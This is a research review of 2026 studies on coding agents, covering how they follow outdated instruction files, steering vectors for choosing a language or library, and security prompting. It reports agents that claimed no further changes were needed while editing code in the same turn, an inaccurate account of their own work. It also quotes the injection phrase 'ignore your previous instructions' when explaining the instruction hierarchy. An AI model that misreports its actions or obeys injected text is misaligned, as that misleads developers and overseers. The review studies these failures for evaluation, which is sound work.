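In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 25 to 35 rules at once. They identified many of the rules that oppose a model's defaults by running tasks without the rule. Twelve models obeyed 66 to 79% of the rules that opposed their defaults, on average about 6 percentage points below their rate for all rules. The exact percentages are uncertain because another language model judged most cases, and a similar set-up agreed with human judges only 69% of the time in an earlier check.

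Sharma (2026) reports a similar level of compliance in *ContextCov*, where agents that had the instruction file only as text met 67.0% of its constraints. Sharma suspects that agents sometimes imitate nearby code instead of obeying the file, which is the reverse of what Xu and Wu found. But the benchmark did not vary the surrounding code, so it can't show how often this happens. A long list of rules and a large repository could lower compliance even when the file and the code don't conflict.

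### Does the rank of the message decide?

Xu and Wu explain their result by how the instruction file and the existing code reach the model. Both agents receive the instruction file in a user message, and Claude Code introduces it with a warning that these instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior". The existing code arrives later, as the output of a tool that opens files.

AI companies train models to give some sources priority over others, so that a web page containing "ignore your previous instructions" can't take over an agent. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) lists the sources, from highest priority to lowest, as system prompt, user, conversation history and tool output. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used this kind of training to raise GPT-5 mini's average score on 16 benchmarks of this ordering from 84.1% to 94.1%. Xu and Wu argue that an outdated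 instruction still has high priority, while the code that contradicts it has low priority because it reaches the model as tool output.

They predicted from this that agents would follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that the added sentence would reverse the outcome because it is also an instruction. Both predictions held, but a simpler explanation would also explain both results. "Use print() for progress messages" is a request, unlike a line of existing code, so an agent that simply did what it was asked, without ranking its sources, would follow the file and would switch to the code when the user asked.

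The experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues fits the simpler explanation somewhat better. Their standard was an ordinary project file, STYLE.md, which the tasks apparently told the agents to reread. If so, the model received its text as tool output, just as it received the code. The agents still followed the standard in every contested decision in 39 trials. However, the instruction to read the file may have given it some of the user's authority. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether the agents followed it because of its authority, the form of its text or the order of reading.

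Other evidence is also mixed. Huang and colleagues tested conflicting rules from different sources in 916 runs with nine older models. The models tended to follow rules in system prompts, project files and user requests over rules in the descriptions of tools and skills. That supports some ranking of sources, but the test didn't cover tool output, such as code that an agent has read. In Xu and Wu's own data, Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about money and about configuration, which a single rank for the whole file can't explain.

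Moving the same text between sources would be a better test. A tester could move the outdated rule from the instruction file to a README that the agent opens, or paste the existing code into the user's message. If a source's rank matters, the rule should lose influence and the code should gain it.

Contradicting a rule may not be enough to stop agents from following it. McMillan added a second file that contradicted the `// @tracked` rule by prohibiting ordinary comments inside functions. Compliance was 63.7% without the contradiction and 64.1% with it. Xu and Wu's sentence may have worked much better because it specified which source to follow when two conflict.

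### Three real outdated lines

Another kind of outdated instruction names a folder that has moved, so the agent can't carry it out. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three such lines from active open-source projects: a command for running tests, the location of some code, and a procedure for adding a component. Each was correct until the developers moved the files it names.

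Claude Code fixed bugs in these projects with the line unchanged, corrected or removed. The experiment included 732 runs across 22 tasks, using Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The tool-call counts in the table are typical values per run for Sonnet.

| Line | Version | Runs that used the old path | Sonnet's tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | Left outdated | 78 of 80 | 7.8 |
| | Corrected | 0 of 80 | 5.8 |
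| | Removed | 1 of 80 | 7.8 |
| Procedure | Left outdated | 55 of 80 | 7.9 |
| | Corrected | 0 of 80 | 6.8 |
| | Removed | 20 of 80 | 7.8 |
| Code location | Left outdated | 0 of 84 | 5.3 |
| | Corrected | 0 of 84 | 5.5 |
| | Removed | 0 of 84 | 5.3 |

Compared with removing the line, keeping the outdated test command made agents 96 percentage points more likely to try the old path. The outdated procedure made them only 44 points more likely, because agents often guessed the old folder from the layout of the code even when no file mentioned it. The outdated code location had no effect, but no task in that project required the file it names, so the result doesn't show that agents ignore locations in general.

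In the procedure case too, agents followed the line much more often when they needed it. They went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report described only the general area of the problem, and in 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function.

This control didn't extend to the finished code. Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run under every version. In 130 of the 133 runs where they tried the old path, they then found the right place, usually by searching the repository. In four of the test-command tasks, all 15 of Sonnet's runs produced the same patch.

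Mehtiyev and colleagues found an effect on tool calls or token use in only one case. With the outdated test command, Sonnet made about two more tool calls per run than with the corrected one, an increase of a third. This result is exploratory and doesn't survive correction for the number of comparisons. Sonnet's token use also rose, from 152,000 to 195,000, but not significantly. The researchers detected no difference in tool calls or tokens for Haiku on the test command, or for either model in the other two cases. Haiku's runs varied so much that the researchers could have missed an increase of several calls.

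The outdated command also did harm that the success rate and the number of calls don't show. It pointed to a test folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests. But the agents passed its output through a program that shortens it, so the system reported success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated line, the first check of the repaired code tested nothing.

Removing the outdated test command saved Sonnet no calls, because it then had to work out how to run the tests itself. So it is better to correct a useful command than to delete it. A script can find many outdated commands by checking whether the paths in them exist. Outdated conventions are harder to detect, because someone has to decide whether the instruction file or the code is right.

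### What agents write about their own compliance

A developer who reads only an agent's replies can misjudge which instructions it followed. Claude Code told users that the outdated file conflicted with the code in 79 of Xu and Wu's 80 runs without the added sentence, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. In one reply, it listed the modules that used logging and other current conventions and said that they "go against CLAUDE.md", treating the code as wrong rather than the file.

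In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) looked for replies that contradict the agent's actions. They gave Codex and Claude Code 50 short Java programs and 10 larger student projects, all already in good condition. A simulated user then asked ten times in a row for more refactoring, which means improving the structure of code without changing what it does. The user never said what to improve. Five models made edits in 2,546 of 3,000 turns, although most of the measurable improvement came after the first request.

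Agents often wrote that no more changes were necessary but edited the code in the same turn. On the short programs, Claude Opus 4.8 did this in 24.3% of the turns in which it wrote such a statement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 36.0%, and the three GPT models in between 4 and 16%. On the student projects, Opus did it in 71.7% of such turns.

These percentages are probably too high. Jiang and colleagues found the statements with a keyword search, which flagged 430 of the 454 turns without edits and roughly 167 turns with edits. They count those 167 as errors when they assess the search and as contradictions when they assess the agents. Some may be neither, since a reply like "I simplified the last method, and no further changes are needed" is consistent with an edit in the same turn. Someone would have to read the replies to find out how many are real contradictions.

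The edits agents made after first stopping don't depend on keywords. On the short programs, Opus first left the code unchanged after about three turns on average. In later turns, it changed lines totaling 6.7 times the length of the original program. The user had asked again each time, so the agent was following the latest request. But a developer who expected the agent to keep leaving the code alone after its earlier refusal would have been wrong.

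Agents can also follow an instruction without mentioning it. In 60 of its 80 runs without the added sentence, Codex followed the outdated file and didn't tell the user about the conflict. In the study by Mehtiyev and colleagues, agents cited the instruction file before first using the old path in only 2 of 133 runs, and 21 of the final replies reported that the line was out of date. No agent corrected the line, though none had been asked to.

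Asking agents to report conflicts helps. When Xu and Wu included their sentence requesting a report, both agents named at least one conflict in every final reply. The model judging the replies recorded only whether they named any conflict, so it is unclear how many of the four or five conflicts in each project the agents listed. Xu and Wu measured compliance separately, using a script that read the new code.

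## Choosing a programming language by prompt or by steering vector

If the user doesn't name a programming language, the model has to pick one, which is a larger choice than the similar one between `print` and logging. Researchers have tried to influence that choice of language by adding words to the prompt and by adding vectors to the model's activations.

### Python by default

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models programming tasks that didn't mention any language. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-Coder. Each model used Python for 90 to 97% of the tasks from six benchmarks.

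The team also described five projects for which Python is a poor choice because speed or control over memory matters, such as a trading platform with very short delays. Each model wrote the initial code for each project 100 times. Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 pairs of model and project, which the abstract reports as "58% of cases", and JavaScript was the most used in 8. No model ever used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety.

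The models could name better languages when asked, but they mostly used the language they had ranked first for a project in only 7 of the 40 cases. For the trading platform, GPT-4o mini ranked C++ first and Python fifth, then wrote the code in Python all 100 times.

In two appendices, Twist and colleagues varied the prompts for GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-Coder. The first concerns libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. The main prompt told models to use at least one external library, which might have inflated the use of popular ones. Making libraries optional or removing the instruction hardly changed which libraries the models imported. Telling them to use only Python's standard library "unless strictly necessary" reduced external imports, but the remaining ones still came from the same small group.

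The second appendix shows that adding one sentence to the prompt can change which language a model uses. When Twist and colleagues added "Think step by step about which coding language you should use and why" to the trading platform prompt, GPT-4o mini's use of C++ rose from 0 to 88%, and its use of Python fell from 100 to 9%. When they instead told it to first list the best languages and then use the list, it chose C++ every time. Across the two models, five projects and three such sentences, the top-ranked language was the most used in 23 of 30 combinations, compared with 3 of 10 without an added sentence. None of the sentences names a language, so the models' defaults are strong only when the prompt doesn't ask them to consider which language to use.

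Some of the defaults are also less stable than they look. In the main experiment, at temperature 0.7, Qwen2.5-Coder used C++ all 100 times it wrote a library for parallel processing. In a repeat of the task at four temperatures from 0 to 1.5, it used Python in 56 to 69% of its answers. Temperature can't easily explain the difference, since 0.7 is well inside the tested range. Perhaps the hosting company had changed something, or the original 100 answers were not independent.

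Newer models and agents may choose differently. Twist and colleagues cite early evidence that coding agents in real repositories use a wider range of libraries. But *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites research in which models favoured particular cloud companies and replaced services in existing code without being asked.

### Making a vector for a library

Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, tried to change such defaults without changing the prompt. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: CodeGemma, Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.1. They steered each model in both directions between five pairs of alternatives:

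- Python and C++
- PyTorch and TensorFlow, two libraries for neural networks
- Matplotlib and Seaborn, two libraries for charts
- NumPy and CuPy, which do similar calculations on ordinary processors and on graphics processors
- STL and Boost, which are C++'s standard library and a large collection of additions to it

To steer a model towards Seaborn, for example, they went through these steps:

1. They had ChatGPT write 100 prompts that ask for Seaborn, 100 that ask for Matplotlib, and 100 neutral ones that mention neither. (For Python and C++, they took 162 existing problems and made them neutral by deleting the function signature, which gives the language away.)
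2. They ran the model on the first two sets. At each layer, they averaged the activations over the last few tokens of each prompt, then over all the prompts in the set. By the last tokens the model has read the whole request, so their activations can reflect all of it.
3. They subtracted the Matplotlib average from the Seaborn average, which gave one candidate vector per layer.
4. They divided the prompts in half at random. On one half, they added each layer's vector in turn, counted how many outputs used Seaborn, and kept the layer with the highest count.
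5. They tested that layer on the other half. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, judged which library each output used.

Steps 4 and 5 use separate prompts because the best of around 30 layers on the first half will have done well partly by luck, and fresh prompts remove that advantage.

### Steering with and against the request

Rahman and colleagues present their results mainly as charts and describe them in the text without percentages:

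| Model | Neutral prompts | Prompts that ask for the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma | Steering often decides the choice almost completely | Strong effects on several of the major pairs |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Strong effects, but rarer options are harder to reach | The strongest effects of the three models, and the most uneven |
| Llama 3.1 | Weaker and less consistent effects | Moderate effects |

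Without steering, the models mostly chose common options such as Python and NumPy, and rarely used C++, Boost or CuPy. Steering towards the common options was also more successful. For neutral prompts, this is partly because the models would mostly have chosen those options anyway.

Prompts that ask for the opposite avoid this problem because they tell the model to use CuPy, yet steering still often led it to use NumPy. The vectors for PyTorch, TensorFlow, Python and STL also worked well against an explicit request, while those for Boost, Seaborn and CuPy were weaker and less consistent. A vector may override a request more easily when it pushes the model back towards its default.

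The team also varied the steering strength from 1 to 4.5 for CodeGemma and the two chart libraries. Greater strength produced more of the target library, but beyond a moderate level the outputs became repetitive or incomplete. The way the vector is built suggests why. At strength 1, steering turns the average activation for Matplotlib prompts into the average for Seaborn prompts:

Matplotlib average + 1 × (Seaborn average − Matplotlib average) = Seaborn average

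At strength 4.5, it moves the activation past the Seaborn average by 3.5 times that difference. Ordinary requests for Seaborn probably never produce such activations, so the later layers receive values unlike those they were trained on.

### What a plain request would achieve

Rahman and colleagues present steering as a way to control code "beyond what prompting alone can guarantee", but they didn't measure what prompting alone achieves. To measure that, they would have to add "use Seaborn" to the neutral prompts and run the model without steering. If nearly all the outputs then used Seaborn, steering could hardly do better.

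Tests that steer against an explicit request need the same baseline. Suppose that, without steering, prompts asking for CuPy produce CuPy in 70% of outputs and NumPy in 30%. If steering towards NumPy raises its share to 80%, the vector has changed the choice in 50% of outputs, not 80%.

The team also didn't run any of the code. The judge decided only which language or library an output matched, so a C++ program that doesn't compile could count as a success. The Python and C++ problems come from MultiPL-E, a benchmark with its own tests, so the team could have measured Pass@1 for that pair if the neutral prompts had specified the function's name. The baseline for steered C++ should be C++ that the model writes on request. Many models are worse at C++ than at Python, so a comparison with unsteered Python would wrongly attribute that difference to the vector.

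For most users, steering that overrides their request is a fault. A more useful test would steer toward what the user requested, for instance by combining "use CuPy" with the CuPy vector. This might help if a model often ignores requests for rare libraries.

### One neuron for C++

Scientists often need C++ because it runs much faster than Python. Sharma and Raman (2025), in *Steering Conceptual Bias via Transformer Latent-Subspace Activation*, gave five models 84 scientific programming problems, 25 times each. None chose C++ often. Three usually chose Python, but Qwen2.5-14B chose Julia, a language for scientific computing, on two thirds of the problems.

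They first tried to increase the use of C++ by changing a single neuron, one of the many small units that make up each layer. They calculated which tokens each neuron's weights favour and picked the neuron that most favours "CPP", a common abbreviation for C++. During generation, they added a fixed amount to that neuron's activation. In Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, this raised the share of C++ from under 10% to nearly 100% on most problems. Doing the same with a neuron for "Python" made almost every answer Python.

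The size of the effect depends on the prompt, though. When Sharma and Raman restricted the model to Python and C++ in another test, it chose C++ in about 73% of its answers without steering. Steering with the neuron raised this to between 80 and 100% on almost every problem. If the two prompts were otherwise alike, narrowing the options alone added more than 60 percentage points.

The neuron may also work mainly by changing the label at the start of the answer. This label names the language of the code, and the researchers used it to identify the language in the second test. The neuron is in the model's last layer, where it can directly raise the score of the token "cpp". Once the model has written that label, it tends to continue in C++. Starting the answer with the label might therefore work just as well, without changing any activations.

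Sharma and Raman found the method fragile. The best neuron and amount to add depended on the model and the wording of the prompt. They explain that a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, especially in large models, so one neuron rarely represents a whole concept. If the method works mainly through the label, that would also explain some of the fragility, since a different prompt may lead the model to begin its answer differently.

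### Choosing a vector for each prompt

Sharma and Raman's second method, G-ACT, adds a steering vector at each of many layers, chosen from several candidates. To make the vectors, they ran the model twice on each training problem, once asking for C++ and once for Python, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. A clustering program sorted these differences into four groups, and the average of each group became a steering vector. One group came from about 20 simple tasks such as sorting and binary search, and another came from descriptions full of scientific variables.

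For each new prompt, a small classifier at each layer, called a probe, predicts the prompt's group, and the software adds that group's vector. G-ACT extends an earlier method, ACT, which instead compares the activations with every group's average. The researchers also train the probes further while the model processes text with the vectors added.

Most of the results are about the probes, not the code. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the further training raised the probes' average accuracy from 40.5% to 55.6%, with the largest gain in the first seven layers. In Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, average accuracy rose from 6.3% to 19.1%. Both figures are below chance, since that model had only three groups and random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

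Yet in the examples Sharma and Raman describe, both models wrote only C++ when steered. Perhaps picking the wrong group does little harm, because every vector points from Python towards C++. If so, a single average vector might work as well as G-ACT, but Sharma and Raman didn't test one. They also don't report what share of G-ACT's outputs across the benchmark were in C++.

The probes also make generation slower. These are the average times per run:

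| Method | Llama 3.2, 3B | Llama 3.3, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.25 s | 27.8 s |
| ACT | 6.78 s | 38.7 s |
| G-ACT | 4.55 s | 32.6 s |

G-ACT adds 40% to the small model's running time and 17% to the large model's, whereas adding "write this in C++" to a prompt takes a few tokens.

Sharma and Raman didn't check systematically whether the steered code was correct, but the programs they print give some idea. One task was to solve a set of linear equations with the Gauss–Seidel method, which improves an estimate step by step. With the neuron changed, the 3B model wrote a C++ function that stores the solution in a local variable and never returns it. With G-ACT, it wrote a C++ function that deletes the solution from memory at the end, so the caller doesn't get the solution in either case. The unsteered Python version is also wrong. After its first pass it no longer uses the right-hand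 side of the equations, and on its own example the result shrinks towards zero. The errors may therefore come from a weak model and not from the steering.

### Inserting an algorithm instead of describing it

Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, ran the generated code and steered both the programming language and what the program computes. Their method relies on the intermediate results that a model stores for each prompt token and looks up while it writes. Every prompt ended with the same formatting instruction. After the model had processed the whole prompt, the researchers blocked its access to the task description and let it use only what it had stored for this shared ending.

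The researchers removed the instructions and tested 26 models on 31 tasks in 10 programming languages. The models that were best at coding still wrote many correct programs, so they must have stored much of the request in the activations for the end of the prompt. The researchers could then change the request by changing those activations.

For instance, to make a model write a Haskell function that multiplies the digits of a number, they took the activations of prompts that ask for this function in other languages and subtracted the activations of prompts that don't specify a function. They added the difference to the activations of a prompt that asks for Haskell but doesn't say what to compute. They could insert the language in the same way, or insert both the language and the function into a prompt that mentions neither.

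Most of the programs written by two of Google's Gemma 4 models, Qwen3.6-27B and RWKV-7 passed all six tests, even when the researchers inserted both the function and the language. Inserting a third choice, between a loop and recursion (a function that calls itself), was much harder. The experiments used only four simple functions on digits, which the models could already write with the description hidden. Success fell somewhat when the prompts that supplied the activations were worded differently from the prompt that received them.

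Another experiment allows a direct comparison with text. Each prompt showed a program and asked for the same function again in the same language. In the first condition, the model had access to the program. In the second, it had no access to the program and had to use the state it had stored for the end of the prompt. In the third, it received that stored state in a prompt that did not contain the program. The table gives the number of correct programs out of 40.

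| Model | Program visible | Program hidden | State inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 40 | 31 | 32 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40 | 18 | 18 |
| RWKV-7 13B | 40 | not tested | 40 |

Inserting the state worked about as well as hiding the program, so the transfer lost almost nothing. The Gemma and Qwen models had not stored everything they needed. RWKV-7 can't look back at earlier tokens and has to carry all its information forward in one state, which may be why it lost nothing. The comparison favours text, because a model that can see the program can copy it. The four models copied it word for word in 149 of 160 cases. After receiving the inserted state, the Gemma and Qwen models reproduced it word for word in only 1 of 120 cases, so they were evidently writing new code for the same function.

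Text is also better at conveying details. Christensen and colleagues asked Gemma 4 31B for a function that adds up digits, with up to ten extra instructions, such as variable names or comments. The model followed all of them when it could see them. Without them, it needed a longer shared ending to store more instructions, and it was more likely to lose the ones that mattered less to the computation, which are the kind of style rules developers put in instruction files.

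### Correct programs that don't comply, and the reverse

An inserted state can produce a correct program that doesn't use the strategy the state is labeled with. When Christensen and colleagues prompted Gemma 4 31B to add up squared digits in Java by iteration, it wrote a `while` loop. When they inserted the state for "iteration" from a Haskell prompt, it wrote a recursive function instead. That function gives the right answer, but a user who wanted a loop wouldn't get one. Haskell has no ordinary loops, so the state probably reflected how Haskell programmers handle repetition. The researchers conclude that a state for a strategy also carries some information about the language it came from.

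The opposite happened when the researchers used activations from other functions and languages to insert a change to a function, such as squaring its result. RWKV-7 wrote a correct program in 111 of 160 cases, Qwen3.6-27B in 88, and the two Gemma models in 71 and 48. In 48 of RWKV-7's 49 failures, the program visibly included the change but got the computation wrong, so a tester who checked only for the change would have counted almost every RWKV-7 program as a success.

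These experiments provide less evidence about whether steering can override an explicit instruction. When Christensen and colleagues replaced one function or language with another, they hid the words that named the original, so the model had no conflicting request to read. On Mistral Small 3.2, they also tried leaving the words visible, but changing the activations for the ending didn't override them. When they hid the words, steering succeeded more often, but the model became much worse at writing code.

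Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, often overrode a visible request. The two teams used different models and tasks, but where they steered may also matter. Rahman's team added their vector to every token, while Christensen and colleagues, in their main experiments, changed the model's stored state only once, before it began to write. Christensen's team also tried adding vectors to each token as Mistral Small 3.2 wrote it. They show those results only in a chart, but conclude that models that don't keep a reusable state at the end of the prompt have to be steered differently.

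## Asking for secure code and steering towards it

Anyone can check whether a model followed an instruction to write C++. The instruction to "write secure code" gives only a goal, so the model has to infer where the program could go wrong and how to prevent it. Even the error rule in Cheng and Mastropaolo's prompts was more specific, since it required the model to handle invalid inputs.

Ordinary use of a program doesn't show whether the model made it secure either. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) had six coding agents rewrite part of a Java application that runs a system command. All six versions passed the functional tests, but two would have let an attacker run other commands on the server.

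### Counting correct and secure programs

The simplest measure of security is the share of outputs with a known weakness. By itself it can mislead, because a program that does nothing has no weaknesses. Testers therefore also report the share of outputs that are both correct and secure:

correct and secure = correct × secure among correct

Suppose 80% of a model's programs are correct and 60% of those are secure, so 48% are both. If a reminder raises the secure share of correct programs to 75% but lowers correctness to 64%, 48% of all programs are still both correct and secure.

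Testers find weaknesses in two main ways, and both miss any weakness the testers don't check for. They can attack the running program, and a successful attack proves that it is vulnerable. They can also use a static analyser, which searches the source code for risky patterns without running it and sometimes flags safe code.

### A general reminder and a specific one

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests models on writing the server side of 28 web applications, each in 14 combinations of programming language and framework. The benchmark runs functional tests on the resulting 392 programs and then attacks them. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct code for 62% of the tasks. The attacks succeeded on around half of each model's correct programs.

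The benchmark has three versions of the prompt. One doesn't mention security, one has a general reminder to follow security best practices, and one names the weaknesses that the attacks will target. The benchmark's creators call the third version unrealistic, because developers rarely know all the weaknesses in advance, and use it to estimate the most that prompting could achieve.

Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, gives the published results for Claude Opus 4.5 as of October 2026. Converted from percentages to numbers of programs, they are:

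| Reminder | Correct | Correct and secure | Correct but vulnerable | Secure among correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 338 | 220 | 118 | 65% |
| General | 332 | 259 | 73 | 78% |
| Specific | 317 | 269 | 48 | 85% |

The general reminder clearly helped. It raised the number of programs that were both correct and secure by 39, from 56.1% to 66.1% of all tasks, though it reduced the total number of correct programs by 6.

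The specific reminder raised the share of correct programs that were secure even further, but it produced 15 fewer correct programs than the general one. The number of programs that were both correct and secure rose by only 10, or 2.6 percentage points. A gain that small could be due to chance, especially since the 392 tasks are versions of only 28 applications. By this measure, naming the weaknesses may have added little to the general reminder.

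Other models may respond differently. In the original BaxBench study, the general reminder helped reasoning models but not others, as Andročec (2026) notes in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*.

### Reminders for current coding agents

Wu and colleagues tested newer models as agents on code from 150 projects with known vulnerabilities. They removed the vulnerable code and asked the agents to write it again from a description that never mentions security. For each project they removed a function, whole files or a larger part of the source code, which gave 450 tasks. The six agents passed the functional tests on 74 to 91% of the tasks, but their code was both correct and secure on only 16 to 25%. The tasks come from code where someone had already made a mistake, and the selection favoured difficult cases, so the rates don't measure how often agents write vulnerable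 code in ordinary work.

Wu and colleagues then reran four of the agents with one extra sentence, which asked for code that is "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". Here are the results without and with the sentence, in percent:

| Model | Correct | Correct and secure | Secure among correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1 → 87.6 | 24.7 → 46.2 | 27.7 → 52.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 → 91.8 | 22.0 → 37.6 | 24.6 → 41.0 |
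| GLM-5.3 | 87.1 → 87.6 | 21.3 → 38.2 | 24.5 → 43.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 → 70.4 | 18.0 → 19.1 | 24.5 → 27.1 |

For three of the models, one general sentence about security raised the share of correct and secure programs by 16 to 22 points with little change in correctness. These models could evidently avoid many of the weaknesses but didn't by default. DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly improved. Wu's team found gaps in basic defences in a sample of its failures, such as input checks that didn't actually validate the input, so the model may have had less security knowledge for a reminder to bring out.

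Even with the reminder, almost half of GPT-5.6 Sol's correct programs were still vulnerable. The three models that improved wrote correct and secure code about 50% of the time on tasks about memory errors and file paths, but stayed near zero on tasks where the program must not reveal private data or contact certain addresses. Wu and colleagues conclude that models lack some knowledge of secure coding. But the task descriptions don't specify which data are private or which addresses are off limits, so the models may instead have lacked information about the project. A reminder that stated the policy would help to separate these explanations, but Wu's team tested only a general reminder.

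Insecure code already in a project can also limit the effect of a security reminder. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents identical tasks in two versions of a project, one with secure examples of similar code and one with insecure examples. In real C and C++ projects, the share of secure implementations was 35.4% lower on average when the similar code was insecure. General security hints reduced the copying of insecure code but didn't stop it.

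An instruction to follow the existing code style made the copying of security flaws worse. Xu and Wu's remedy for outdated instruction files was nearly the same instruction, so a developer who adopts it might also want to tell the agent not to copy security flaws.

When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. A separate request for a review may therefore catch some of what a reminder misses, although the team only asked about vulnerable code, so the figure doesn't measure false alarms. More work doesn't automatically help, since agents in Wu's experiment generally took about as many steps to write secure code as to write vulnerable code. What they do in those steps seems to matter more. *SecureVibe* (2026) found that the security of GPT-5.6 Sol's correct programs correlated more strongly with writing a relevant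 security control (0.47) than with testing for the weakness (0.20).

### Detailed requirements and their side effects

Developers can require standard protections even though they can't list every weakness in advance. Andročec had Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 build 100 web applications each, with and without a paragraph of such requirements. The requirements included salted password hashing, secure session cookies and checks on who may access what.

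Scanners reported 35% fewer problems per application with the paragraph, and the effect was about the same for both agents. Nobody confirmed that the reported problems were exploitable. The scanners probably also look for some of the measures that the paragraph requests, such as security headers, so part of the drop may reflect agents following the paragraph more than applications becoming safer. The only functional check was whether the applications start, so the experiment can't show whether more of them were both correct and secure.

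The paragraph also led the agents to use about twice as many external packages, and often to add logins to applications that had no users. High-severity problems in the agents' own code fell by nearly half, but the extra packages brought more high-severity warnings.

Farinha's experiments show that security can improve while the number of usable programs barely changes. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 requirements selected by a tool he built and tested it on the 28 BaxBench applications in one framework. Among correct programs, the secure share rose from 65% to 86%. But the number of correct programs fell from 26 to 21, so the number that were both correct and secure rose only from 17 to 18.

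By Farinha's count, four of the six programs that stopped passing failed because they were stricter than the task required, which arguably made some of them better. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the functional test used a password of five. The joint measure can therefore underestimate the benefit of a security instruction if the functional tests depend on insecure behavior. Even without this problem, 28 programs per condition were too few to reliably detect a moderate gain.

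### A steering vector for security

Rahman and colleagues' vectors push a model from one named library to another. Security covers many unrelated choices, so it's less obvious that one vector could improve it. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, tried this with a method called SCS-Code:

1. They took pairs of short programs, one vulnerable and one with the flaw fixed, from a public dataset.
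2. They showed a model both programs in one prompt, labelled A and B, and asked it to choose. They then supplied the answer themselves, once with the letter of the secure program and once with the other letter, and recorded the activations at every layer.
3. They subtracted the average for insecure answers from the average for secure ones. The secure program was A about half the time, so the effect of the letter itself should cancel out. After 50 pairs, more data hardly changed the vector.
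4. They added the vector at each layer in turn and kept the layer where it changed the model's choices most. This was layer 12 or 13 for most models and 15 for StarCoder2.
5. At that layer, they added the vector to the activations of every token, both in the prompt and in the new code, with a strength of 1.

The vector thus comes from choosing between finished programs, a different task from writing one. The team also used the vector from Python programs for every other language.

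They tested six open models from 2024 or earlier, with 7 to 16 billion parameters. The main benchmark, CodeGuard+, has 91 incomplete programs in Python, C and C++ for the model to continue. Unit tests check whether the result works, and it counts as insecure if either of two static analysers, CodeQL and SonarQube, flags it. These are the results without and with steering, in percent:

| Model | Correct | Correct and secure |
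|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 52.9 → 53.1 | 33.0 → 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 75.9 → 78.8 | 49.7 → 52.9 |
| Mistral | 73.2 → 76.5 | 44.2 → 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 80.3 → 84.4 | 52.8 → 60.3 |
| Code Llama | 68.1 → 65.7 | 42.1 → 48.2 |
| StarCoder2 | 73.0 → 72.9 | 45.5 → 46.4 |

Steering raised the share of programs that were both correct and secure by 4 percentage points on average, though StarCoder2's gain was within the margin of error. Correctness fell noticeably only in Code Llama. Five random vectors of the same length had no effect on Llama 3.1, so the direction of the vector matters.

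In Llama 3.1, however, the improvement came mostly from correctness. Averaged over the prompts, 61.5% of its correct programs were secure without steering and 61.9% were secure with it. Perhaps the vector also captures the difference between careful and careless code.

Stronger steering made Llama 3.1's results worse. At a strength of 3, 48.4% of its programs were both correct and secure, slightly fewer than without steering. But the share of programs that the analysers accepted, whether or not they worked, kept rising, so a tester who measured security alone would have chosen too high a strength.

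### A weak prompt to compare with

Wendlinger and colleagues compared steering with only one kind of prompt, a comment about security placed before the unfinished code. Such a comment is a poor substitute for an instruction because a model continuing a file may write more comments instead of code, which the team found happened often. With the comment, 81.7% of StarCoder2's distinct outputs that compiled counted as secure, but only 13.7% of its outputs were both correct and secure.

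A second benchmark, CWEval, allows a closer look. It has more than 100 tasks in five languages and checks security by running the programs instead of scanning them. Each cell gives the percentage of correct programs, followed by the percentage that were correct and secure:

| Model | Neither | Security comment | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 33.3 / 13.6 | 28.0 / 13.0 | 37.2 / 16.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 42.2 / 16.8 | 33.0 / 17.0 | 41.2 / 20.1 |
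| Code Llama | 40.5 / 19.0 | 27.4 / 13.1 | 38.9 / 20.1 |
| Mistral | 40.4 / 17.0 | 22.1 / 11.8 | 39.9 / 18.9 |

All four models wrote the most programs that were both correct and secure when steered. But the comment made working code about as secure as steering did. Dividing the second number in each cell by the first shows that 46 to 54% of correct programs were secure with the comment, 45 to 52% with steering and 40 to 47% with neither. This comparison is rough because the comment may have led the models to solve a different, perhaps easier, set of tasks. Still, steering's advantage seems to come mainly from not reducing the number of correct programs.

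The results are similar with ten attempts per task. Code Llama produced at least one correct and secure program on 51% of the tasks with the comment, 42% with steering and 39% with neither. Mistral also did best with the comment, while the other two models did best with steering.

Neither Rahman's team nor Wendlinger and colleagues compared steering with simply asking the same model for secure code. Wu's one-sentence reminder produced much larger gains than Wendlinger's steering did, but in far more capable models. A reminder might do little for models as small as Wendlinger's.

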